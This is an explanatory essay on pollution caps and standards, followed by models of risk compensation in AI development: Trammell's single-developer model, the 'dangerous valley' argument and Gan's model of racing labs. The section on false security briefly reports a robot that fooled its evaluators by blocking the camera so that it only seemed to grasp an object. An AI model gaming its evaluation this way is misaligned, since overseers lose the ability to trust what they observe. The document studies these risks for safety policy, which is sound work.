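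The United States used all three kinds of rule on sulphur dioxide. In the late 1980s, according to Helfand, new power stations could emit no more than 520 nanograms per joule of fuel, and some coal plants had to have scrubbers. In 1990 Congress added a cap on the power industry's total emissions. From 2010 the cap was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980. To comply, companies could fit scrubbers, buy low-sulphur coal or buy permits from others.

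By 2010 the industry was emitting about 5 million tons, far below the cap of 8.95 million. Western coal had become cheaper to transport, and the EPA and several states had introduced stricter rules. Permits lost nearly all their value. The cap had ensured that emissions would not exceed its limit, but the later cuts came from the stricter rules.

### Europe and China

The European Union's emissions trading system covers around 40 per cent of the EU's emissions, mostly from power stations, factories and flights within Europe. According to Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, emissions in these sectors have halved since 2005. The cap fell by 1.7 per cent a year until 2020 and now falls by 4.3 per cent a year. Each cut is a percentage of a fixed starting amount, so the cap can reach zero, and under current rules it would do so in 2039. Companies buy about 57 per cent of the permits at auction and receive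 the rest free.

Emissions would have fallen somewhat without the cap, because European governments subsidised wind and solar power in the same years. But the cap, unlike the subsidies, limited total emissions, so if electricity demand had surged, companies would have had to find cuts elsewhere or pay more for permits.

China's national system began trading in 2021 and is now the world's largest. According to *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, it covers 3,680 large emitters in power, steel, cement and aluminium, which together emit about 8.3 billion tonnes a year, more than 65 per cent of the national total. Companies trade permits as they do in Europe, but the government hands them out according to how much each company produces. A power station that emits less than the benchmark per unit of electricity has permits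 left over, and the more it generates, the more it can sell, which is the subsidy in Holland and colleagues' equation.

S&P Global reports that emissions in the Chinese system rose from 4.5 billion tonnes in 2021 to 5.2 billion in 2024, an increase of about 16 per cent. The rate limits permitted this rise but did not necessarily cause it, because China's demand for electricity was growing quickly in those years.

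In 2025 China's cabinet announced that absolute caps would start by 2027 in industries with fairly stable emissions and would form the basis of the whole carbon market by 2030, according to Gas Processing News' *China's carbon market to introduce absolute emissions caps from 2027* (2025). The environment ministry's September 2026 allocation plan still ties free permits to emissions per unit of output, according to LexisNexis' *MEE Releases Allowance Allocation Plan for National Carbon Market* (2026). A draft of the plan lowered the average benchmark for power stations by 0.35 per cent a year, according to Sxcoal's *China tightens carbon market rules, cuts free quotas for power sector* (2026). At that pace, the number of permits rises if electricity output grows by slightly more than 0.35 per cent a year. The government's new five-year plan also sets its goal for the market as a rate, a cut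 of around 3 per cent in emissions per unit of product, according to Xinhua's *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026).

### Too many permits, and more later

The textbook claim that nobody can offset a binding cap holds only for the emissions the cap covers, and only while the government leaves the cap unchanged. Both conditions have failed in practice.

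A government can set the cap too high, as happened in the early years of the EU's carbon market. According to Carbon Brief, a British climate news site, governments gave away virtually all permits from 2005 to 2007 and 96 per cent in the next phase. When a government bases free permits on forecast emissions, companies gain from a high forecast.

Companies can save unused European permits for later years, so a surplus today allows more pollution in the future. To reduce the surplus, the EU held back 900 million permits from auctions between 2014 and 2016 (Clean Energy Wire, 2019).

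A government can also loosen a binding cap, and the people it constrains have a reason to ask for this. If demand for driving grows by a quarter in the worked example, the price of fuel rises from 3 euros to over 6, and drivers will press for more permits. Holland and colleagues recall that a permit market for air pollution in California almost collapsed during the state's electricity crisis, because critics blamed its fixed limits for high electricity prices.

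In July 2026 the European Commission proposed lowering the cap more slowly. It would shrink by 3.7 per cent a year from 2031 to 2035, instead of 4.4, and by 1.7 per cent a year from 2036 to 2040, so companies could still receive new permits in the 2040s. Free permits would continue until 2038 rather than 2034. Ten governments, including those of Italy and Poland, had called the system an "existential risk" to some of their industries. The environmental group WWF estimates that the change would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions, while Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, puts it at about 1.4 billion. Member states and the Parliament have to agree on the final text.

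The EU has tightened this cap more often than it has loosened it, but these episodes show that the total stays fixed only as long as the political decision behind it does.

### Emissions outside the cap

When a cap raises costs in one place, some of the pollution may move elsewhere. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the increase in emissions outside the capped area divided by the reduction inside it. If European steelmakers emit 10 million tonnes less and foreign ones emit 2 million tonnes more as a result, leakage is 20 per cent.

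Some leakage happens without any factory moving. When a capped region burns less oil, the world price of oil falls and other countries buy more of it. This is the fuel-price effect from the last section, so Gillingham and colleagues' estimate of 20 to 30 per cent for oil applies here too. The cap moves this part of the rebound to other countries, where it offsets some, but not all, of the cap's reduction.

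It is harder to tell how many factories leave because of a cap, since cheap energy and growing markets also attract steelmakers abroad. The EU gives free permits to industries that face foreign competition so that they stay. In 2026 it began to phase in a charge on some imported goods, based on the emissions from making them. The charge can discourage a company from moving its cement works to a country without a carbon price and selling the cement back to Europe, but it has no effect on the price of oil.

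Offsets create another gap. An offset is a credit for cutting emissions outside the cap, for instance by protecting a forest in another country. A company may use it in place of a permit. If the cut is real, the world's total emissions do not change. If the forest was never in danger, total emissions rise because no cut elsewhere balances the company's extra pollution.

Under the Commission's 2026 proposal, credits from abroad would enter the European system from 2036. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve*, puts the number at 260 million. If a third of them were worthless, about 87 million extra tonnes would reach the atmosphere. *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market*, a statement by the EEB, a network of environmental groups campaigning against the proposal, objects that such credits often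 lack "environmental integrity" but gives no measurements. The risk is still real, because credits depend on a guess about what would have happened without the project, while permits are checked against measured emissions.

### The waterbed effect

A binding cap also cancels out extra savings. If a city in the fuel example replaces its diesel buses with electric ones and saves 5 units, total fuel use stays at 50. The city's fuel supplier needs 5 fewer permits, the price of permits falls, and drivers elsewhere buy the fuel. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another. The drivers are responding to a lower price, as in the rebound effect.

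In Europe this meant that a country which closed its coal plants early might not reduce the EU's total emissions at all, because its neighbours could generate more electricity using the permits it no longer needed. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Understanding overlapping policies*, treat this shift of production within the capped area as internal carbon leakage.

In 2018, the EU reformed the Market Stability Reserve, a store of emission permits that it had already created and that began operating in 2019. When companies hold more unused permits than a set threshold, the EU withholds permits equal to 24 per cent of the surplus from the next year's auctions and puts them in the reserve. Under the reform, the EU permanently cancels permits from 2023 onwards when the reserve grows too large. *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (Perino, 2018) argues that extra emission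 cuts under the cap can therefore lower total emissions for a time, instead of only freeing permits for others to use.

Suppose the closed coal plant leaves one permit unused. Each year the reserve takes 24 per cent of what is left, which adds up to about 75 per cent of the permit after five years. If the reserve is already above its limit, the EU cancels that 75 per cent, and total emissions fall by three quarters of a ton. The effect is temporary because the reserve takes in permits only while the surplus is large. Once companies have used up most of their spare permits, a ton saved in one place again allows a ton to be emitted elsewhere.

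The same rules can make a policy backfire if a government announces it long in advance. If a country promises to close its coal plants in ten years, companies expect permits to be cheap by then and save fewer of them now. The surplus shrinks, the reserve takes in fewer permits, and the EU cancels fewer, so total emissions may even rise. In the University of Hamburg interview *Emissions trading* (2018), Perino called the new rules "ludicrously complicated and yet generally ineffective" and said that a minimum price for permits would have been simpler.

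The EU has nevertheless cancelled more than 3 billion permits since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). That is more than the extra emissions WWF expects from the slower cap. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to end cancellation, according to ICAP, an international partnership of governments with carbon markets. Member states and the Parliament decided to keep it but to cancel permits only when the reserve holds over 700 million, up from 400 million. The Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* on Votemap, a website that tracks the Parliament's votes. The Commission also wants to halve the reserve's intake rate to 12 per cent from 2028. The reserve would then take only about 47 per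 cent of the coal plant's unused permit in five years.

Extra effort can also affect the cap through politics. Before the reform, the climate campaign group Sandbag (2016) argued that much of the surplus might never return to the market. One reason it gave was that a large surplus makes deep cuts look cheaper, which gives politicians the confidence to set tighter caps. If so, the city's electric buses reduce emissions once the next cap is negotiated.

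### What standards do better

A cap requires someone to measure total emissions, which is possible for a few thousand large chimneys but much harder for millions of exhaust pipes. Fullerton (2001) points out that where emissions are difficult or impossible to measure, the authorities can at least check that every power station has a scrubber and every car has a catalytic converter to clean its exhaust. Farm runoff is even harder to measure because nitrates wash off thousands of fields into the same river, so regulators often limit the fertiliser a farmer may spread per acre.

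Checking that equipment is installed does not prove that it works. A power station can switch off its scrubber, and a worn-out catalytic converter looks much like a new one. An inspector can find these faults on a visit, but nobody can inspect an emissions total that no instrument records. Similarly, an AI regulator can find out whether a company has commissioned an outside audit, but has no instrument that measures the chance of a catastrophe.

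A standard can also spread a technology faster than a cap would. Under a cap, companies make the cheapest cuts first, which for sulphur often meant switching to a different kind of coal. A requirement to fit scrubbers guarantees sales for their manufacturers, who usually learn to build them more cheaply as they build more. Foreign companies can then buy the cheaper equipment, so a rule in one country can reduce pollution in others, the opposite of leakage. How often this happens is disputed. According to IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions*, supporters of environmental rules expect them to spur innovation, while opponents expect them to raise costs and drive firms elsewhere.

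Rate limits are also easier to keep when the economy grows faster than expected, because they let emissions rise with demand. China's planners could start with a rate limit while output was growing and leave the absolute cap for industries whose emissions had levelled off. That flexibility allowed 700 million more tonnes of emissions a year by 2024.

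## When one AI developer becomes safer: a model of the rebound in risk

Risk compensation works like the rebound effect, except that fear rather than cost holds people back. A driver with a safer car may drive faster, follow other cars more closely or go out on an icy night, because a crash has become less likely or less harmful.

Fear guides drivers less precisely than prices do, because a driver has to guess how dangerous her car is and may overestimate how much a new safety feature protects her. She also cares about the danger itself, at least the danger to herself, whereas a driver who saves petrol may not care at all about carbon dioxide. If she drives faster because her car is safer, she may crash more often and still think the extra speed is worth it, but pedestrians face the extra danger without benefiting from the speed.

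### Safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, windscreens that are harder to break through, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such devices. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, looked instead at how many people had died, allowing for economic and other influences, and concluded that drivers had offset practically all of this benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. He argued that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks.

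Most later researchers found a much weaker response. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and the required designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and linked the standards to fewer occupant deaths per mile. It also linked them to somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman had reported. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting behaviour. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some, but the engineering gains far outweighed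 it.

Seat belt laws give a cleaner test because American states introduced them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts reduced total road deaths, though by less than the federal road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for compensation. According to FORRT's replication database entry, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2023 and linked the stricter kind of law, under which police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, to 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

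Newer equipment also seems to help. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports up to 39 per cent fewer claims for cars that combine automatic emergency braking with features such as lane departure warnings. The claims come from ordinary traffic, so they already include any change in how people drive. However, people who buy such cars may have been more careful to begin with. The evidence on helmets is less consistent. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with them.

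The response is easier to see in motor racing. Econlib quotes a 2010 paper by Pope and Tollison on NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where serious injuries had almost disappeared while accidents per race had increased. Drivers used some of the extra protection to race faster or closer together. Measured by injuries, this offset only part of the safety gain, because the equipment made each crash much less harmful.

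In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell warns against concluding from the car studies that compensation does not exist. He repeats a well-known thought experiment in which the government bans seat belts and fits every steering wheel with a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest, which would make everyone drive more carefully. He also thinks studies may miss slow changes, because drivers need years to notice that crashes have become less deadly, and governments need time to raise speed limits.

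### A developer chooses how far to go

In Trammell's model, a single AI developer makes a single decision. Its AI system either causes an existential catastrophe as soon as the developer deploys it or turns out to be safe. Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which represents both how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. Real developers also do their own safety work, and might do less of it when outsiders do more. Trammell leaves this out to isolate the effect of safety work on *C*.

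The probability that no catastrophe happens, which he calls survival, is

survival = e^(−C/S)

where *e* is about 2.718. For small risks, the chance of catastrophe is close to *C*/*S*, which is a scale of *C* multiplied by a rate of 1/*S*. Doubling the safety work halves the rate.

If a catastrophe happens, the developer's payoff is 0. If all goes well, its payoff is *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without the AI system is than a catastrophe. Trammell defines one unit of capability as whatever increase adds 1 to the developer's payoff, so the straight line from capability to payoff is only a choice of units. He also sets *C* = 0 at the most capable system that carries no risk at all, so a developer at zero can still offer harmless products. On average, the developer can expect

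expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more capability raises the payoff if all goes well but makes that outcome less likely. The developer should increase *C* until the gain from the next small step equals the loss:

e^(−C/S) = (1/S) × e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The left side is the gain, which arrives only if there is no catastrophe. The right side is the extra chance of catastrophe multiplied by everything the developer would lose. Dividing both sides by e^(−C/S) leaves *S* = *C* + *k*, so the best choice is

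C = S − k

Below this level the gain from another step exceeds the loss, and above it the loss exceeds the gain. If *S* is less than *k*, the formula gives a negative number and the developer stays at zero. Otherwise, putting the best choice back into the survival formula gives

survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

| Safety work *S* | Capability if *k* = 0 | Survival if *k* = 0 | Capability if *k* = 1 | Survival if *k* = 1 |
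|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 37% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 10 | 37% | 9 | 41% |

A developer with *k* = 0 thinks life without the AI system is as bad as a catastrophe. It matches every increase in safety work with an equal increase in capability, so the probability of survival stays at 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent. In the terms used for fuel, the rebound is 100 per cent.

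With *k* = 1, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Doubling *S* from 2 to 4 would cut the chance of catastrophe from 39 to 22 per cent if the developer stayed at one unit of capability. Instead, the developer moves to three units and the chance rises to 53 per cent, a rebound of about 178 per cent. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if *k* is negative, meaning the developer considers life without the AI system worse than a catastrophe. Trammell thinks a positive *k* is more typical.

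### Safety work as a price cut

After the safety work doubles, a developer can have four units of capability for the same chance of catastrophe it previously had to accept for two. Each unit now carries half as much risk, just as each kilometre costs less in a car with a more efficient engine.

As with fuel, backfire occurs when the price elasticity of demand is above 1. In Trammell's model, the price of capability is 1/*S*, and the elasticity for small changes is *S* ÷ (*S* − *k*). This is 1 when *k* is zero and above 1 when *k* is positive. With *k* = 1, the elasticity is 2 when *S* is 2 and about 1.1 when *S* is 10.

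A small increase in capability raises the developer's payoff by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) per unit and lowers survival by a proportion of 1/*S* per unit. The developer does best where the two are equal, so when *S* doubles, *C* + *k* also has to double. If *k* is zero, *C* doubles and the danger is unchanged. If *k* is 1 and *S* rises from 2 to 4, *C* rises from 1 to 3, so capability grows faster than safety and the danger increases.

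The developer is acting rationally. Its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9 to 4.1 as *S* goes from 2 to 4 to 10, because the larger prize more than makes up for the lower chance of getting it. The extra capability is worth something to the developer, just as the extra car trips in the rebound effect are worth something to the driver.

These results depend on how danger grows with capability. Trammell tries a version in which survival is 1 − C²/S, so the first steps add very little danger. With *k* = 0, survival is then two thirds whatever *S* is. With *k* = 1, it falls from 85 to 81 to 77 per cent as *S* goes from 2 to 4 to 10, a milder backfire. The results do not hold when survival is S ÷ (C + S), although Trammell says they do. With that formula, each further step adds less danger than the one before, so once *S* is greater than *k* the developer always gains by going further and has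 no best choice. It would go as far as its money and chips allowed, and after that more safety work would only raise survival.

### Adding a cap

One of Trammell's suggestions is a policy that raises *S* and also limits *C*. He doesn't calculate the effect, but it follows from the model. Suppose *k* is 1 and the law caps *C* at 1. Once *S* reaches 2, the developer wants *C* to be at least 1, so it goes up to the cap and stays there. Survival is then e^(−1/S), which increases with more safety work.

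| Safety work *S* | Survival with no cap | Survival with a cap of 1 | Survival with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 78% | 47% |
| 10 | 41% | 90% | 74% |

The same safety work lowers survival by 20 percentage points without a cap and raises it by almost 30 under a cap of 1. A cap of 3 doesn't bind until *S* passes 4, so safety work lowers survival up to that point, just as it would without a cap, and raises it afterwards.

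A better engine does not change total emissions under a binding emissions cap, but the cap on the AI developer limits scale, so safety work lowers the total risk. A law that limited the risk itself would be more like the emissions cap. If it required a survival probability of at least 90 per cent, the developer could build a system with about 0.2 units of capability when safety, *S*, is 2 and about 1.05 when *S* is 10. The developer would use every improvement in safety to build something more capable, and survival would stay at 90 per cent.

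A cap on capability does not replace safety work either. With *C* held at 1, survival reaches 99 per cent only when *S* is about 100. The developer also gives up more under the cap as safety improves, so it has more reason to ask for a looser limit. At *S* = 10, its expected payoff is 1.8 under the cap and 4.1 without it.

### How much more does the developer want?

So far, the developer's payoff can grow without limit as *C* increases. Trammell considers this unrealistic, because at some point more capability or wider deployment costs more than it brings in, even if there's no danger. He therefore adds a ceiling on *C*, beyond which the developer gains nothing. This ceiling has the same effect in the formula as a legal cap, so the last column of the table also describes a developer with no use for more than three units. Survival is 100 per cent while *S* is at most 1, falls to 47 per cent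 at *S* = 4 and then rises again.

Early safety improvements in aviation seem to have increased the total number of crashes by making flying common. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Later improvements greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight, and airlines offset little of that gain because a reckless flight would be only slightly cheaper and save passengers a few minutes. A racing driver can greatly improve his chance of winning by going a little faster, and he holds back because of the danger. Trammell thinks this difference in how much people can gain by taking more risk largely explains why compensation is stronger in NASCAR than in ordinary driving, and stronger in driving than in flying. It also gives him an intuition for why a race between AI developers may make compensation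 worse.

Trammell uses drugs as another example. People apparently find heroin more enjoyable than alcohol, but most avoid it because it's so dangerous. He expects that if heroin were as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually take it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does.

In Trammell's own model, the developer raises *C* one for one with *S* up to the ceiling and then stops responding. He finds this too abrupt. Making aeroplanes 1 per cent safer might make pilots slightly more careless, but not by as much as 1 per cent. More realistically, the response would weaken gradually as the developer approached its ceiling.

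The main objection to applying the model to AI is that developers may already be at this ceiling. A commenter on Trammell's post argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers are holding back a lot because of danger. The commenter did not think this was happening and considered it plausible that it never would. A developer already going as fast as it can cannot speed up when its systems become safer, so safety work simply reduces risk. In the model, if the ceiling is 1, survival rises from 61 to 78 to 90 per cent, as it does under the cap.

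Trammell largely agreed about the present. When he published *Notes on risk compensation* in May 2024, he thought that the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, and that safety concerns were not holding developers far below their ceiling. He expected this to change if new technology offered enormous benefits together with large risks. Suppose *S* is 4 and a new method for building much more powerful systems raises the ceiling from 1 to 9. The developer moves from one unit to three and stops there because of the danger, and survival falls from 78 to 47 per cent. More safety work then leads it to build more capable systems, until it nears the new ceiling.

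In his reply, compensation is a prediction about the future, and whether it is true depends on whether AI companies are now holding back, which can be judged from their conduct. The reader's second argument applies even if they are. Where everyone is holding back, the danger comes mostly from whichever developer is least worried. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one company presses ahead because it alone sees no danger. Trammell welcomed this possibility and answered that, if so, concern about compensation is a reason to make sure safety research keeps helping people agree.

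### What the developer believes

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith treats restraint on capabilities, progress on safety and the evaluation of risk as separate factors in safe development. In Trammell's model, restraint is a low *C*, safety progress is a higher *S*, and the quality of evaluation determines whether the developer knows the true chance of survival.

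If the developer thinks twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *k* = 1, survival is 22 per cent when *S* is 2, 17 per cent when it is 4 and 15 per cent when it is 10. The misjudgement makes a catastrophe far more likely at every level of *S*, but survival still falls as *S* rises, as it did before. Trammell notes that an error of constant proportion doesn't change whether safety work helps or backfires.

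Overestimating what each addition of safety work achieves is worse. If the developer believes that the danger falls with the square of *S*, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 leads it to raise *C* from 3 to 15, and survival drops from 22 to about 2 per cent. Underestimating the effect makes people safer. A developer that believes the danger falls only with the square root of *S* chooses one unit of capability when *S* is 4, and survival is 78 per cent instead of 47. Trammell therefore recommends safety work that lowers risk by more than people think. Keeping safety work secret would be the extreme form of this, but he notes that secrecy is rarely possible, because a developer has to know about a safety method to use it.

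AI developers have particular reasons to overestimate how safe their systems are. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that work on alignment, which they define as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended, can create a false sense of security. In one of their examples, a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it. A method may also work well on current systems and fail on more capable ones, so a year without incidents may lead a company or a government to expect later models to be safe too. Companies can also exaggerate their safety work to improve their reputation or avoid regulation, as some do with environmental claims.

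This gives a regulator another way to reduce compensation besides a cap. Trammell suggests that anyone who thinks a developer underestimates its risks could try to convince it that they are higher, for example by testing its models for dangerous abilities. Such tests don't make the system itself safer, but they can lower the *C* the developer chooses.

Trammell prefers safety work that makes moderately capable systems safer without doing as much for the very capable ones that developers avoid because of the danger. The lock on a company's model storage, described earlier as the AI counterpart of a scrubber, comes close. Suppose thieves have a 10 per cent chance of stealing any dangerous model and causing a catastrophe with it, however capable it is. A better lock that halves this chance raises the chance of survival by the same proportion at every positive level of *C*. It therefore gives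 a developer already above zero no reason to go further, though it could persuade one at zero to start.

The rebound also takes time, so risk is lower until developers have learned about a safety method and built something more capable with it. The rebound in road transport is similarly smaller in the short run than in the long run. Trammell recommends working where this lag is long. He adds that the lag also makes compensation hard to measure, since a researcher who sees no faster development a month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about its long-run effect.

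### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, safety work can make a catastrophe more likely even if the developer alone bears the consequences. In reality, a company that deploys a dangerous system gets most of the profit, while everyone shares the danger. Guest and colleagues argue that this imbalance creates a "dangerous valley" between systems that are too unsafe for anyone to deploy and systems that are safe enough for everyone.

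The model has three levels of alignment. If a system is very badly aligned, even a selfish company will not deploy it, because a catastrophe would hurt the company too. If the system is very well aligned, the company deploys it and accidents are unlikely. At the middle level, the risk is low enough for the company to accept but too high for society. Safety work that moves a system from the lowest level to the middle one leaves society worse off, even though the system itself has become safer.

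Trammell's formula can illustrate the valley numerically. Suppose again that *k* is 1, and that people outside the company lose as much in a catastrophe as the developer but gain only a quarter as much from each unit of capability. Without the system, everyone's payoff is 1.

| Safety work *S* | Developer's choice of *C* | Developer's expected payoff | Outsiders' expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
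| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.89 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 9 | 4.07 | 1.32 |

Outsiders are worse off than they would be without the system until *S* reaches about 6.3. If they could decide, they would allow no dangerous capability until *S* passed 4, and at *S* = 10 they would choose six units where the developer chooses nine. With nine units, the chance of survival is only 41 per cent. Outsiders are still better off in the model at that point because it puts no upper limit on what AI can give them, but few people would accept a 59 per cent chance of catastrophe for any benefit.

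A cap of one unit would raise the outsiders' payoff from 0.83 to 0.97 at *S* = 4, but lower it from 1.32 to 1.13 at *S* = 10, because they would then want more capability than the cap allows. A government that never revised the cap could therefore end up with one that is too tight.

Guest and colleagues propose other remedies. Under a licensing system, a regulator with interests closer to society's could refuse a deployment that the company wants. A windfall clause would commit companies to share profits above a very high threshold, which reduces what they gain from taking a risk. If the developer in the example kept only a quarter of its gains, it would make the same choices as the outsiders and deploy nothing dangerous until *S* passed 4. A clause that applied only to very high profits would have a smaller effect.

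They also want fewer organisations to be able to deploy dangerous systems, which would require better protection against theft and possibly limits on access to large amounts of compute. A cautious developer with a high *k* offers little protection if someone with a lower *k* can steal its model. The valley also exists before deployment, because a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous during training. Deciding whether to start or continue a training run raises the same problem, and safety work that makes a company comfortable with a larger run can take it into the valley before there is any product to license.

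## When several developers compete: how much of a safety gain is lost

Trammell's developer decides alone, but real AI companies race against rivals. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three developers, or labs, compete during a "takeoff period" that starts when an AI model can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. All three labs finish at the same level of capability and choose only how fast to get there, so scale in this model means speed.

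Gan starts with each lab using 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. At those shares, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. He took both figures, which are assumptions, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### How the danger builds up

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Gan's equation for it, with simpler symbols, is

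hazard = (a + b × speed) × e^(−S)

Here *a* is the danger of using a model of the current capability, which accrues every month even if the lab makes no progress. The term *b* × speed is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Both *a* and *b* rise with capability. The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both dangers. With 5 per cent of compute going to safety, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research multiplies the later hazard by about 0.36.

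The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a chance of about 11 per cent. Gan's 75 per cent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months of the race, when the models are strongest.

A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. At the labs' starting speed, an extra month removes about 0.108 from the cumulative hazard through knowledge and adds about 0.026 through exposure, a net reduction of about 0.083. If safety research taught the labs nothing, slowing down would only add exposure, and nobody in the model would want to do it.

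### What a month of delay has to achieve

If any lab causes a catastrophe, every lab loses everything. Otherwise each lab keeps a business worth, say, 1 unit, and one of them also wins commercial leadership, worth 3 units. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning leadership. Three labs that arrive together each have a one-third chance, while a lab that arrives a year before the other two has a 55 per cent chance.

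Suppose one lab delays by a month while its rivals carry on. Its chance of winning drops from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5 per cent. It also loses 0.25 per cent because it gets its money later. In return it reduces the danger from its own models, but those account for only a third of the industry's danger. The delay pays only if it cuts the hazard on the lab's own path by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. Gan calls this figure the hurdle, and for any number of labs it is

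racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs, and *r*, the monthly discount rate, is 0.25 per cent. κ, which measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, is 7.5 per cent. π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, is one half. The first term is then 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent.

A common rule slows all three labs together, so no lab loses ground to a rival and the danger from every lab falls at once. The only loss from a month's delay is then the 0.25 per cent for waiting. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile under the common rule for about a thirtieth of the benefit that a racing lab would require.

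These percentages are hundredths of cumulative hazard, not percentages of the risk. If all three labs start from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and one more month cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.083, the chance falls to about 72.8 per cent. A cut of 0.0025 lowers it only to 74.9 per cent, but the month would still be worthwhile under the common rule.

Gan also removes the prize for speed and the shared danger, one at a time. The table shows the result of each change. The 37 months in the second row come from his formula for arrival dates.

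| Situation | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that each count all the danger they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs whose speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing either motive alone would slow the labs a great deal. The two reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as though every gain from speed were three times as large. The share of the extra risk that comes from the prize therefore depends on which motive is removed first. The prize accounts for 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, and 39 per cent if he removes the shared danger first.

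The common rule in the last row almost stops capability research. The labs still reach the end because compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research. Gan chose this rule to maximise the labs' combined payoff, which leaves out their customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the best version allots 7.7 per cent of compute to capability research, with a 30-month takeoff period and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

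### How much of a safety gain the labs give back

Gan then makes safety research more productive, so each month of it yields more knowledge. If it is 1.25 times as productive and the labs keep their speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to about 66 per cent. The expected reduction is 12 percentage points and the actual reduction is 8.9, so the rebound is 1 − 8.9/12, or about 26 per cent.

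| Productivity of safety research | Risk if the labs kept their speed | Research share they choose | Takeoff period | Resulting risk | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 16.9 months | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 15.6 months | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 14.6 months | 44% | 29% |

The rebound is smaller in the last row because the labs already put only 5 per cent of their compute into safety and cannot divert any more to capability. Measuring the rebound in cumulative hazard instead of probability changes the three figures to about 22, 27 and 20 per cent.

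If a common rule held every lab at 50 per cent research, the labs could not respond, and the figures in the second column would be the actual risk, as under the cap on capability in Trammell's model.

Gan also imposes higher safety spending on every lab instead of making the research more productive.

| Compute for safety | Research share racing labs choose | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
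|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
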